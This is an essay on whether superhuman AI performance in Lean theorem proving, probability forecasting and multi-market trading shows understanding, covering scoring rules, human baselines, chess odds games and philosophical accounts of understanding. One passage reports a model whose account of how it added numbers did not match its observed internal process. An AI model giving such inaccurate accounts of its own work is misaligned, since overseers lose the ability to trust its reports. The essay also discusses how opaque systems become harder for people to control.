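# Does superhuman performance on proofs, forecasts and trades show that an AI system understands?

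## Formal tasks, superhuman performance and the two questions about them

A formal task is one in which an exact rule scores the result. Examples include chess, where the rules determine who has won, and proving a theorem in a language that a computer can check. Writing a good biography is not a formal task, since readers have to judge the book and may disagree. Skuse explains in *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* that researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) like to use mathematics as a test because a machine can verify the answers rigorously, without relying on anyone's opinion.

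An exact rule can also score machines that outperform people. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) compares the board game Go with the search for breast cancer in X-ray images. The rules of Go determine the winner however well the two sides play. Experts have to help make the X-ray test, and people struggle to write reliable answers for tasks they cannot do themselves.

Proving theorems, forecasting events and trading in several markets at once are three formal tasks that now serve as marks of superhuman intelligence. People do all three under limits of memory, attention, speed and lifespan. By late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that nobody had been able to prove, including the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirms that proof. AI systems also forecast about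 as well as the best human forecasters and trade in several markets at once.

### The three scoring rules

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in its own language. Lean is the usual choice in AI work. The user first states the theorem, using definitions from a shared library called Mathlib, and then supplies a proof. Lean checks the proof the same way whether a person or a language model wrote it. It translates the proof into a small core language and passes it to the kernel, a compact program that contains little beyond the rules of Lean's logic. The kernel checks that each step follows from definitions, earlier theorems and axioms, which the logic assumes without proof. If one step fails, the kernel rejects the proof. *What is the kernel?*, an online guide to Lean's internals, explains that the kernel is kept small so that anyone who trusts it can ignore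 possible bugs in the search that produced the proof.

An author can leave a gap in a proof by typing "sorry", and Lean then treats the missing piece as an axiom. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore tells readers to print the list of axioms a theorem depends on. For a finished proof, the list should contain no axioms other than three standard ones. This precaution is worth taking because a bug outside the kernel, now fixed, once let Lean mark a bogus proof as checked. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) recounts how the problem was visible in the list of axioms.

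The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement is the one people meant. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard writes this in two lines of Lean, for all natural numbers. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the Lean statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, though it would reject any proof of it. A person has to read the statement to notice the mistake.

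Forecasts need a different kind of rule, because a forecast of 70% is neither right nor wrong. The forecaster gives an event a probability f between 0 and 1. Let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score of the forecast is (f − x)², and the score of a set of forecasts is the average of these squares, so lower is better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens.

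Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they thought. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, points out that forecasters cannot expect to do better by misstating their beliefs under his rule, in which lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster thinks rain is 70% likely. Saying so gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Claiming certainty gives 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, and stating 50% gives 0.25. Whatever probability the forecaster believes, stating it gives the lowest expected score.

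Brier's own formula adds the squared gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives double the figures above. On that scale, ten real rain forecasts scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so the best score for a forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart would have been 0.42, from saying 30% every time. The difference between the two scores measures skill only on those ten occasions. Even a good forecaster scores worse on events near fifty-fifty than on rare ones, and NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, warns against comparing Brier scores across different sets of events. Comparing a system with a human forecaster therefore requires giving both the same questions.

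For trading, profit alone is a poor score, because a trader can raise it by taking more risk. The Sharpe ratio, devised by the economist William Sharpe, corrects for this. MathWorld's *Sharpe Ratio* defines it as S = (r − r_f)/σ, where r is the return on the portfolio, r_f is the risk-free return (roughly, what safe government bills pay) and σ is the standard deviation of the returns, a measure of how widely they swing around their average. Say the risk-free rate is 4% a year. A fund that returns 12% with a standard deviation of 16% has a ratio of 0.5. A fund that returns 8% with a standard deviation of 4% has a ratio of 1. The second fund earns less but scores higher. An investor who borrowed at 4% to double the stake in it would also earn 12%, with swings half as wide as those of the first fund. Institutional Investor's *risk gets riskier* reports that pension plans use the ratio to pick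 money managers.

The ratio also shows why it helps to trade in several markets at once. If four equally risky strategies in four markets each have a ratio of 0.5 and uncorrelated returns, an account that holds all four in equal parts has a ratio of 1, because the ups and downs partly cancel. A trader who can follow only one of the markets doesn't get this gain.

Barring bugs, the kernel's check of a proof is final. Brier scores and Sharpe ratios, however, are calculated from a limited record, and a forecaster or trader with no skill may score well over a short one by luck.

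### Better than whom?

An AI system's performance is superhuman if it scores better than a stated group of people on the same task. The group has to be stated because "superhuman" can mean better than the average person, the best individual, the best group working together, or the best group with good tools and plenty of time. Burden calls the term vague and gives a similar list that includes the average expert. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues proposed a scale, reprinted in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), that reserves "superhuman" for systems that outperform every human. Its lower levels include the 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults.

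Atari video games show how far apart two of these senses can be. Researchers used to score game-playing programs on a scale where random play was 0% and the human baseline, the measured score of human players, was 100%. A program called Rainbow reached a median of 200% across the games, which looks superhuman. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, put the human world records on the same scale and found a median of about 4,400%. They also retrained Rainbow under standard conditions and scored it with the records as 100%. With no time limit on play, its median was about 3%, and it beat the record in 3 of 58 games. Under the usual limit of 30 minutes a game, it beat only one record.

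Tests of language had a similar weakness. By 2023 the human baseline had dropped to eighth place on one collection of ten language tasks, and many people called the leading systems superhuman. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) contrasts such claims with fields where systems have to face the best humans, as the chess computer Deep Blue faced Garry Kasparov.

For a fair human baseline, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose testing people and AI systems under the same conditions, with the same instructions, response format and outside tools. They recommend drawing the human sample from adults with at least a secondary education, but concede that even a system at the 99th percentile of such a sample may fall short of the full range of human ability.

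Groups can set an even higher standard, because a group can forecast better than any of its members. Suppose Ann gives 90% and 50% to two events, Ben gives 50% and 90%, and both events happen. Each has an average Brier score of 0.13. If they average their forecasts, they give 70% to each event and score 0.09, which is better than either scored alone. A system could therefore beat the best individual forecaster and still lose to a group of weaker ones.

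Tools and time are harder to specify, because the human baseline rises as people get better tools. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out that, with no limit on tools, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and handing it the task. They therefore fix the technology available to people at the level of 2010. To count as a superintelligence, a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it must do so on virtually all tasks. Superhuman scores on one formal task, or on three, would not meet that definition.

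The natural comparison depends on the task. Many able mathematicians will already have worked on a famous conjecture that has been open for a century, using the tools of their time, so a system that proves it is naturally compared with them. Forecasting studies can compare a system with the general public or with superforecasters, people selected for a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. The choice is more open in trading, where an analyst may compare a system's return with that of the average fund or the most successful one, and the two comparisons may well lead to opposite verdicts.

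### The two questions

Suppose a system has beaten a named group of people at one of these tasks. Does its performance show that the system understands what it is doing? Does it show anything about whether people can control the system?

Understanding a subject means, roughly, grasping how its parts depend on one another and being able to use that grasp on new questions, though philosophers give rival accounts. The scoring rules do not measure this. If one forecaster studies a country's politics for years and another copies the odds from a betting market, the Brier formula gives them the same score when their probabilities match. Burnell and colleagues deliberately test only what a system can accomplish and leave open how it does so. With people, a good score is usually decent evidence of other abilities too. A bar exam is informative about a future lawyer because people who pass it also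 tend to have other abilities that lawyers need. Burden doubts that the same inference holds for AI systems, in which those abilities may not occur together.

People control a system to the extent that they can set its aims, foresee its effects, correct it and stop it. How much control they have does not depend on the system's skill alone. The chess program Stockfish beats every human player, yet its user can close it at any moment. A computer worm with little or no intelligence may spread faster than administrators can remove it. Burnell and colleagues accordingly treat a system's propensities, such as its willingness to take risks, as something to measure separately from its abilities. Skill could still make control harder, because people who cannot do a task themselves may be unable to tell when a system has done it badly.

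Whether a system understands is a different question from whether people understand what it produces, though the two are easily confused. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin refuted a conjecture of Leonhard Euler's with a computer search, which found that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Anyone can follow this result with pencil and paper, but hardly anyone would say that the search program understood number theory. Conversely, a proof may be too long for anyone to follow, but that alone doesn't settle whether the system that wrote it understands it.

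People can also check a proof without understanding it. The mathematician Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about one of his own proofs, and a team under Johan Commelin verified it in Lean. According to slides from Lean (2026), the team even simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Torres (2026) observes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the checks on that proof establish that the code proves the statement but do not explain the proof. This may do little harm for a theorem, which is true whether or not anyone can follow its proof. But if people cannot follow a trading system's reasons for buying and selling, they will find it harder to predict what the system will do next, and therefore to control it.

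## What human cognitive limits can and cannot serve to measure

Human working memory holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment, and the psychologist Nelson Cowan estimated in 2001 that it has room for only about four items. Most people can pay attention to only one conversation at a time. They take roughly a quarter of a second to react to a simple signal. A 40-year career at 2,000 hours a year comes to 80,000 hours.

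The economist Herbert Simon used the term "bounded rationality" to describe how such limits affect decisions. People cannot work through all their options, so they simplify the problem and accept an answer that is good enough. Their judgment is also noisy. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) point out in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* that the same person often gives different answers to identical questions.

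### How the limits affect the three tasks

A mathematician can keep only a few steps of a proof in mind at once but can write down the rest, so a small working memory slows work on long proofs without preventing it. A limited lifespan is harder to overcome. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a central theorem of algebra, takes up more than 10,000 pages in hundreds of papers. Reading it at an hour a page would take five years of full-time work, and most mathematicians who use the theorem take large parts of the proof on trust.

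Time and attention limit how many questions a forecaster can keep up to date. Someone who spends ten minutes a day on the news about each question can manage 48 questions in an eight-hour day. Working memory limits how the forecaster thinks about each one. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, cites the psychologist Gary Klein's finding that people's mental simulations usually contain about three causes and six steps. In 2014, a superforecaster considering whether Saudi Arabia would support cuts in oil production weighed the country's reserves, its social spending and its weak control over prices, and then wrote, "Feels no-ish, 80%." The answer was right, but Sotala suspects from the word "feels" that the forecaster had no explicit model of how these factors affect one another.

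Limited attention also restricts how many markets a trader can watch, and people react too slowly to take part in the fastest trading. Neil Johnson and colleagues reported in 2013 that US stock prices had crashed or spiked more than 18,000 times in five years, each time for less than 1.5 seconds. Hardly anyone could notice such an event, decide what to do and place an order before it was over.

AI systems escape several of these limits. Genewein and colleagues point out that a language model can take in several books within seconds, and that its operators can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned. A thousand copies could each watch a different market. But people also get around their limits by writing things down, dividing up work and programming computers, so the abilities of one unaided person are a poor guide to what people can achieve.

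### Limit, baseline and ceiling

A human limit is a bound that no unaided person can pass, such as the shortest possible reaction time. A human baseline is the score that particular people achieved, and other people may do far better, as the Atari world records showed. The ceiling of a task is the best score that any person or system could reach, however intelligent.

The best possible performance on a task may be far above that of the best people or only just above it. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, describe two kinds of task that leave little room above human performance. Some, like tic-tac-toe, are so easy that people already do them almost perfectly. Others are so hard that even a superintelligence could not do them well. A system that narrowly beats people may therefore be close to perfect, or it may be only a little better than people at something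 people do badly.

### Head starts in chess

Chess computers have beaten world champions since 1997, so we learn little from another win about how far ahead they are. A better measure is the handicap, or "odds", that makes a match even, such as starting the engine without one of its pieces. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that a one-pawn handicap was at first enough for the best human players to win again. He puts the figure today at about 2.4 pawns.

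The answer depends heavily on how long people have to think. In November 2025, 19 players in Jerusalem faced versions of the engine Leela that a group independent of the regular Leela project had adapted for odds games. Each player had 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move. Leela started 31 of the games without a rook, and of these it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). The organizers estimate that at this speed an extra rook makes an even match for a player rated about 2400, and an extra knight for a strong grandmaster rated about 2600. The knight estimate rests on very few games. If it is right, a world champion, whose rating is higher, should beat Leela when given an extra knight. The organizers value a knight at about three pawns at the start of a game, so this roughly agrees with Alexander's 2.4.

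In blitz, where each player has only a few minutes, people need a much larger head start. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, lost 14–2 to Leela with an extra knight. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that he still lost 9.5–4.5 with an extra rook, worth about four pawns. In a later challenge, Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), several grandmasters tried and only Jeffery Xiong finished ahead, winning 20–14.

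The organizers of the Jerusalem event compared Leela's results without a rook in blitz and in slow games. It performed like a player rated 2909 in blitz and 2321 in the slow games, or 2417 if only the titled opponents count. A gap of 500 points means that the stronger player should score about 95%. Leela still played at blitz speed in Jerusalem, so only the humans had extra time. Since a player knows no more about chess in a slow game than in a fast one, much of Leela's superiority in blitz comes from how slowly people think.

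These results also show that people play well below perfect chess, since a perfect player would almost certainly win every game with an extra rook. They do not show how close Leela is to perfect play. Kolby Mcgowan explains in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the odds versions train by playing a piece down against a network that imitates human play. The odds versions learn which problems people fail to solve, and a perfect opponent would solve them all. Nobody knows exactly how strong perfect play would be, because finding it would mean searching more positions than any computer can handle.

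### How much room forecasting leaves

The best score a forecaster can expect depends on the questions, because part of the uncertainty in forecasting cannot be removed. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening and no available information could sharpen that figure. The best forecast is 60%, and its expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, only slightly better than the 0.25 for answering 50%. If the chance is 95%, the best forecast has an expected score of about 0.05, so knowing the chance improves the score much more.

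Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos tightly limits how well some things can be predicted. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, measurements twice as precise extend a useful forecast by one day, and measurements a thousand times as precise extend it by only about ten. No amount of intelligence can supply the missing precision, though it may still help to predict averages and typical patterns, which are often stable even when single events are unpredictable. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some human behavior unpredictable too, but they consider the larger question of how chaotic the brain is unsolved.

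Daniel Reeves thinks most forecasting is like this. His view goes back to *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010), which compared betting markets with very simple formulas for predicting sports and film results. One formula for American football starts with 58%, the share of games that home teams win, and adds half the difference between the two teams' recent winning rates. If the home team has won 75% of its last 16 games and the visitors 50%, the formula gives the home team about a 70% chance of winning. In predicting the final points difference, the markets had a typical error of 13.3 points and this formula 13.7, a gap of 3%. A formula that gave every home team the same chance had an error of 14.5.

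Reeves concludes in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* that AI forecasters may become slightly superhuman but not much more, at least in the next couple of years. He makes an exception for a true superintelligence, about which "all bets are off". He considers forecasting a special case, a little like the children's game Candy Land, in which the cards decide everything, so nobody can be better than anyone else. He does not think AI progress in general will stall near the human level.

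Alexander puts the odds at 70–30 that AI systems will go far beyond the best human forecasters. He reads the football figures differently. Knowing how good the two teams are cuts the error by 0.8 points, and everything else bettors know cuts it by another 0.4, which he considers a respectable gain because it is half as much again. Sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, and nobody does this for wars or elections. The markets' Brier score on the football games was about 0.04 better than answering 50% every time, while professional forecasters were 0.13 better on the mostly geopolitical questions of the forecasting site Metaculus.

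This comparison proves less than it seems to, because forecasters can score far above 50% without much skill when the questions have obvious answers, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month. Alexander also quotes a check by Goel and colleagues on games between winning and losing teams, where the result is easier to foresee. The markets still beat the simple formula by only a few tenths of a point.

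To estimate the ceiling, Alexander uses a scale on which average people score 0, professional superforecasters about 35, and perfect foresight about 100. He then estimates how high the best possible AI would score if it improved on the best people by as much as some earlier advance improved on what came before. He calls these comparisons anchors. One of them uses Samotsvety, a team of elite forecasters that he places between 40 and 50. For each anchor, he also works out the average probability the AI would give to an event that will happen and that a prediction market puts at 50%.

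| Earlier advance | Best possible score | AI's forecast when the market says 50% |
|---|---|---|
| From a simple statistical model to a prediction market | 56 | 54% |
| From professional superforecasters to Samotsvety | 65 | 56% |
| From the best human chess players to the best engines | 85 | 62% |

Alexander calls this napkin arithmetic, some of it done with AI help, and the results are sensitive to the inputs. If Samotsvety's true score is 40 rather than 50, its lead over the professionals shrinks from 15 points to 5, and the score of 65 in the table falls to 45. The chess anchor assumes people are about three pawns short of perfect play. Blitz results would give a larger gap, and it is hard to say what a pawn corresponds to in forecasting.

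Reeves and Alexander may disagree less than they seem to. Both accept that the ceiling on forecasting accuracy is higher than the best people reach but lower than perfect foresight, and Reeves could call a move from 50% to 54% slight while Alexander finds it exciting. If Reeves is right, though, forecasting is a poor test for intelligence far beyond ours, because a superintelligence and a very good human team would get nearly the same score.

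### How far experts are from the best possible performance

Sotala uses research on human experts to examine the ceiling. He argues that experts do well because practice teaches them which features of a situation matter and what usually follows from them, which they can learn only if the field has regular patterns and gives quick, clear feedback. He reprints a 1992 list that places mathematicians, chess masters and weather forecasters among the professions with good performance, and intelligence analysts and stockbrokers among those with bad performance. Two of the three tasks considered here, political forecasting and trading, resemble work at which human experts have a weak record, so beating experts at them may be a modest achievement.

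People may do poorly at a task because much better performance is impossible, or because they have had no good way to learn it. Sotala thinks there is often room for improvement. Superforecasters predicted events 300 days away more accurately than other participants in their tournament predicted events 100 days away, so most participants fell short of what was possible. An AI system with a larger working memory could build bigger simulations, follow several lines of research at once and correct its model when a forecast failed. Sotala also argues that biological constraints, such as the width of the birth canal and the energy that brains consume, stopped human intelligence from increasing further. It would be a strange coincidence if they had stopped it exactly where more intelligence no longer helps.

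The argument from coincidence is persuasive about intelligence in general, but it does not show that every task allows performance above the best human level. Tic-tac-toe does not. The argument from working memory also has a gap. Sotala himself doubts that superforecasters considered vastly more factors than other people did. They may have chosen better factors, a skill that extra memory would not provide. He does answer the objection that some fields are simply unpredictable. What counts as unpredictable depends partly on who is predicting, since weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had a good theory.

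Researchers also cannot easily predict from theory what a system beyond the human level will be able to do. Genewein and colleagues note that mathematical limits on computation are real but often have little practical effect. For example, chess engines play superbly using approximations, even though no computer will play provably perfect chess. A useful limit would have to rule out good approximations too, and for many problems, building and running an approximation may be the only way to find out how good it can be. Researchers can extrapolate from past test scores, but these forecasts quickly become uncertain, and many tests stop being informative once systems reach the human level.

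### What makes a human baseline sound

Because the ceiling is usually unknown, most claims of superhuman performance rely on a human baseline, and its value depends on who took the test and under what conditions. Csaszar and colleagues, for example, chose 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, paired them, and asked language models which project in each pair would raise more. The projects had started after the models' training data ended, so no model could have stored the answers. For comparison, the researchers gave the same information to 346 managers recruited online and three investors with business degrees.

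A correlation of 1 between the predicted and actual rankings means a perfect forecast, and 0 means no relation. The people scored between 0.04 and 0.45, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74. Neither pooling the people's answers nor combining them with the models' answers beat that score, so the model's advantage was not only over individuals. But managers who answer online surveys are not professional venture investors, three investors are too few to represent the profession, and thirty projects is a small sample. The result supports the claim that the best model outperformed these people on these projects, but not the broader claim that AI has better business foresight than the best investors.

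The three investors worked under supervision and without technology, so none of them could consult an AI system, but they also lost the searches and spreadsheets that investors normally use. Researchers should say whether they want a test without tools, which roughly compares minds, or one with tools, which compares a system with the way people really work.

People with no incentive to try may score below their ability. The organizers in Jerusalem paid for wins and draws so that the players would take the games seriously. In the football study by Goel and colleagues, one group of online workers earned three cents a forecast whether or not they were right, and another group competed for cash prizes under a scoring rule that rewarded accuracy. The two groups' average forecasts had nearly the same overall error, but the flat-rate group's probabilities differed from how often the home teams won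 by 10 percentage points, compared with 5 for the prize group. The groups forecast different seasons, so pay may not be the only reason for this difference.

Even identical conditions may be unfair when the minds being compared are very different. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that people and machines can perform poorly at a task despite having the ability it tests, because something unrelated to that ability may get in the way. When a person plays blitz chess against a machine, for example, both have the same time limit, but it hides much of what the person knows.

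### What exceeding a human limit shows

A system that exceeds a human limit does not have that limit, but it does not necessarily understand more than people do. A pocket calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers faster than anyone can because its memory and speed are better than ours, and nobody concludes that it has a deeper grasp of arithmetic. Likewise, a trading program that reacts within a thousandth of a second is fast, but it may have no knowledge of the companies whose shares it trades.

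More impressive results could have the same explanation. Genewein and colleagues discuss a hypothesis from their coauthor Alexander Lerchner that AI systems may be unable to form truly new concepts because they learn mainly from concepts that people have already put into words. If so, any superhuman performance would come from speed and memory alone. In a thought experiment, they imagine a model trained only on science from before Newton and think it highly unlikely that it would arrive at general relativity, but they leave open whether the hypothesis is true.

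One way to test whether a human limit explains a system's lead is to remove the limit and see whether the lead shrinks, as Leela's did when people had more time. Mathematicians have, in effect, already run part of this test on the Riemann hypothesis. They had more than 160 years, with paper, libraries and eventually computers, and did not find a proof, so slow reactions and small working memories cannot be the whole reason they failed. But 100,000 copies of a system, each working ten times as fast as a person, would do a million years of human work in a year. That much speed and memory might be enough to find a proof that no human community would have had time to reach.

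## What it means to understand

A pupil, a pocket calculator and a language model each multiply 36 by 59 and get 2,124. The pupil notices that 59 is one less than 60, so she works out 36 × 60 = 2,160 and subtracts 36. The calculator runs a fixed routine on the digits. The model answers at once, and its users cannot see how it got the answer. Most people would say that the pupil understands what she did and the calculator does not, but they would disagree with each other about the model. Philosophers have several accounts of what the pupil has that the calculator lacks, and these accounts differ on what evidence would show that a machine has it too.

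### Knowledge, skill, reliability and consciousness

Someone can know why something happened without understanding why. Stephen Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, discusses an example from Duncan Pritchard in which a house burns down and the fire chief tells a young boy that faulty wiring was the cause. The boy now knows why the house burned down, but Pritchard denies that the boy understands why, because he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire.

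Skill can also occur without understanding. A chicken sexer may sort chicks into males and females without being able to say how they tell them apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) accepts that such a person could know a chick's sex, but finds it much less plausible that someone could understand the US Civil War without being able to describe how its elements are related.

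Reliability is different from understanding. A fuel gauge may be right every day for twenty years, but it has no grasp of what fuel is. Many people who understand a subject are less reliable than a simple instrument, and even good mathematicians make mistakes in arithmetic.

A person can be conscious of a toothache without knowing what is causing it. Even the feeling of understanding something is weak evidence of understanding it. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they know how a helicopter gets its lift when they don't, and the philosopher Henk de Regt argues that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. A statement that one understands multiplication is therefore also weak evidence, whether it comes from a language model or a pupil.

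### Explaining, inferring and seeing connections

Alison Hills treats understanding why something is so as a set of abilities. Suppose that p is true because of q. In *Understanding Why* (2016), she proposes that someone who understands why p believes both that p and that q is the reason, and can usually do six things:

- follow another person's explanation of why p
- explain why p in their own words
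- conclude p from q
- conclude p′ from q′, where p′ and q′ are similar to p and q but not the same
- name q as the reason when given p
- name q′ as the reason when given p′

Hills gives the example of someone who learns from a trusted authority that eating meat is wrong because animals suffer on modern farms. If a friend then asks about fish, or about animals kept in better conditions, this person may have no answer. The pupil, by contrast, can explain that 59 groups of 36 are one group short of 60 and conclude that 36 × 58 must be two groups short, neither of which the calculator can do.

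Current language models answer all of Hills's questions well for a sum this simple, but their explanations may not be accurate. When researchers at Anthropic asked one model how it had added two numbers, it described the method taught in schools, which was not what they had seen it do internally. Altered cases are better evidence, provided they are not already in the model's training text. Hills also requires belief, so anyone who thinks that language models have no beliefs will deny that they meet her conditions, whatever they answer.

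Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding*, accepts that understanding involves such abilities but denies that they amount to practical know-how. She thinks they are the same cognitive abilities that people use in ordinary cases of knowledge. If she is right, a machine that had knowledge in the full sense would need no new kind of ability to understand.

Jonathan Kvanvig is more interested in how people understand whole subjects. He thinks this centrally involves "the grasping of relations between items of information" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In his view, the information must be true and fit the person's evidence, but the person may have come by it through luck. Kvanvig imagines a reader who happens to pick the only accurate book in a room full of falsified histories and learns from it why the Comanche dominated the southern plains. He thinks she can understand this even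 if the luck keeps her from knowing it. Grimm and others object that nobody can come to understand the world by sheer luck.

This dispute matters for language models because they acquire most of their information by learning to predict the next word of a text, whether or not the text is true. If Kvanvig is right, learning this way need not count against them. A tester would instead check whether a model's answers across a subject are accurate and fit together. The calculator fails because it has no body of connected information.

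Grimm holds that understanding something means grasping what it depends on, and so being able to say what would have happened if things had been different. If the boy sees that sound wiring would have saved the house, he already understands a little, though the fire chief understands much more. Grimm compares this with a cook who knows that the onions she is chopping are making her eyes water, and a chemist who knows that certain sulfur compounds are responsible and can therefore predict that another vegetable containing them would have the same effect.

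Arithmetic needs a slightly different treatment, because 36 × 59 could not have been anything but 2,124. Grimm considers someone who trusts a calculator that 207 + 86 = 293. This person knows the sum but does not see that it must be true. The pupil sees how a product depends on its factors. The calculator will also give the right answer to 36 × 58, but it computes it from scratch, and nothing in it connects the two results. A tester looking for a grasp of dependence in a language model should therefore ask about the connection itself, for example how much any product changes when one of its factors rises by one.

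### Shortcuts and compact representations

De Regt calls a scientific theory intelligible to scientists if they can use it to see roughly what will happen. In a phrase that Grimm quotes, they "can recognize qualitatively characteristic consequences of [the theory] without performing exact calculations". For example, a physicist who understands the kinetic theory of gases can see without equations that heating a gas in a sealed container makes its molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often and the pressure rises.

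Suppose a classmate swaps two digits and writes 2,214 as the answer to 36 × 59. The pupil can reject it at a glance because the answer must be less than 36 × 60, or 2,160. The calculator can find the mistake only by doing the whole multiplication, so it fails de Regt's test despite its perfect accuracy. A language model might pass. We could test this by asking it which direction a result will move in when the problem is too large for it to calculate exactly.

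This test arguably measures a human limit in part, because people value shortcuts when exact calculation takes them too long, and a machine that finishes in a millionth of a second needs them less. But no computer is fast enough to calculate everything, so a system that searches for proofs, like a chess engine, also has to judge which lines are promising without calculating them fully. De Regt also holds that a theory's intelligibility depends on the skills of the people who use it. If machines can have the relevant skills, a theory could be intelligible to a machine but not to any human scientist.

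Daniel Wilkenfeld has proposed two compatible accounts of understanding. In 2013 he suggested that people understand a thing when they have a mental representation of it that they can modify in small ways to draw useful conclusions. In 2019 he argued that understanding is a kind of compression, so that people understand a subject better if they can generate the same useful information from less. For example, one pupil could memorize the answers to all 8,100 multiplications of one two-digit number by another. A second pupil could learn the 81 products of the digits 1 to 9 and a rule for splitting numbers into tens and units. The second pupil stores far less and can also multiply three-digit numbers.

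The calculator does surprisingly well by the standard of compression, since a small circuit handles every pair of numbers that fits on the display. But it lacks a representation that it can modify. It can't use the fact that 59 is close to 60, or work out that the same calculation gives the number of tiles on a floor. So compactness alone is not enough, and Wilkenfeld's earlier condition is also needed. A language model's correct answer to one calculation is no evidence of compactness, because the model may have stored the answer. Researchers have to test the model on more calculations than it could have stored, or look inside it.

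### Meaning, consciousness and degrees

John Searle thought that no test of behavior could settle whether a machine understands. He argued that a program handles symbols purely by their form, that thoughts have meaning, and that rules about form cannot produce meaning by themselves. If he is right, running a program is never enough for understanding, however good the answers are. His Chinese room, a thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, was meant to support the third claim, which is the one most critics reject.

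Searle pointed out in 1980 that people say an adding machine "knows how" to add. He took this as a figure of speech, because the symbols mean something only to the people who built the machine or use it. He held that a programmed computer understands nothing, and would have said the same of the language model. He thought a machine could understand, since he regarded the brain as a machine. But in his view, the evidence would have to show that a machine had the brain's power to produce conscious, meaningful thought, and neither its answers nor its program could show that.

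Daniel Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for doing a job well without understanding it. Termites build elaborate mounds, but no termite has a plan of the mound or a reason for its shape. The architect Antoni Gaudí had both a plan and reasons for the shape of his church in Barcelona, which looks a little like a termite mound. Dennett also saw competence without comprehension in Alan Turing's work on computers, which showed that a machine could do perfect arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is.

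Dennett thought understanding consists of many competences and comes in degrees, and is not a separate ingredient that Gaudí had and termites lacked. A small child who says "Daddy is a doctor" may know that doctors help sick people without knowing that they need training or that someone could pretend to be one. She sort of understands what she is saying, and there is no moment at which she begins to understand it fully. On this scale, the calculator is close to the bottom because it has one narrow competence. The pupil is much higher, and the model's place depends on how many related things it can do.

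Dennett's view fits ordinary speech better than Searle's, since people readily say that someone understands a subject a little. Dennett's view is harder to apply to machines if, as Burden suspects, their abilities do not occur together as people's do. A model may explain a theorem clearly but fail at a question that a child finds easy. The model and the child may then be impossible to place on one scale, and listing what each can do may be more useful.

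### Understanding in mathematics

Mathematicians often publish new proofs of theorems that they already know to be true, which would be pointless if a proof only served to establish truth. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, gives an example that goes back to the ancient mathematician Diophantus. Both 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2² are sums of two squares, and so is their product, 65 = 4² + 7². The same holds whenever two sums of two whole-number squares are multiplied together. A proof with school algebra simply multiplies out the brackets and rearranges them:

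(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Anyone can check this line, but it doesn't explain where the right-hand side came from. Another proof uses the Gaussian integers, the numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. The norm of a + bi is a² + b², so every sum of two squares is the norm of a Gaussian integer. The norm of a product is the product of the norms, and the theorem follows. For instance, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i, and taking norms gives 5 × 13 = 4² + 7² = 65.

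Both proofs establish the same theorem, and a proof assistant would accept either. But someone who has followed the second can also replace i with the square root of −2 and see that numbers of the form a² + 2b² must behave in the same way. This is the sort of altered case that Hills has in mind.

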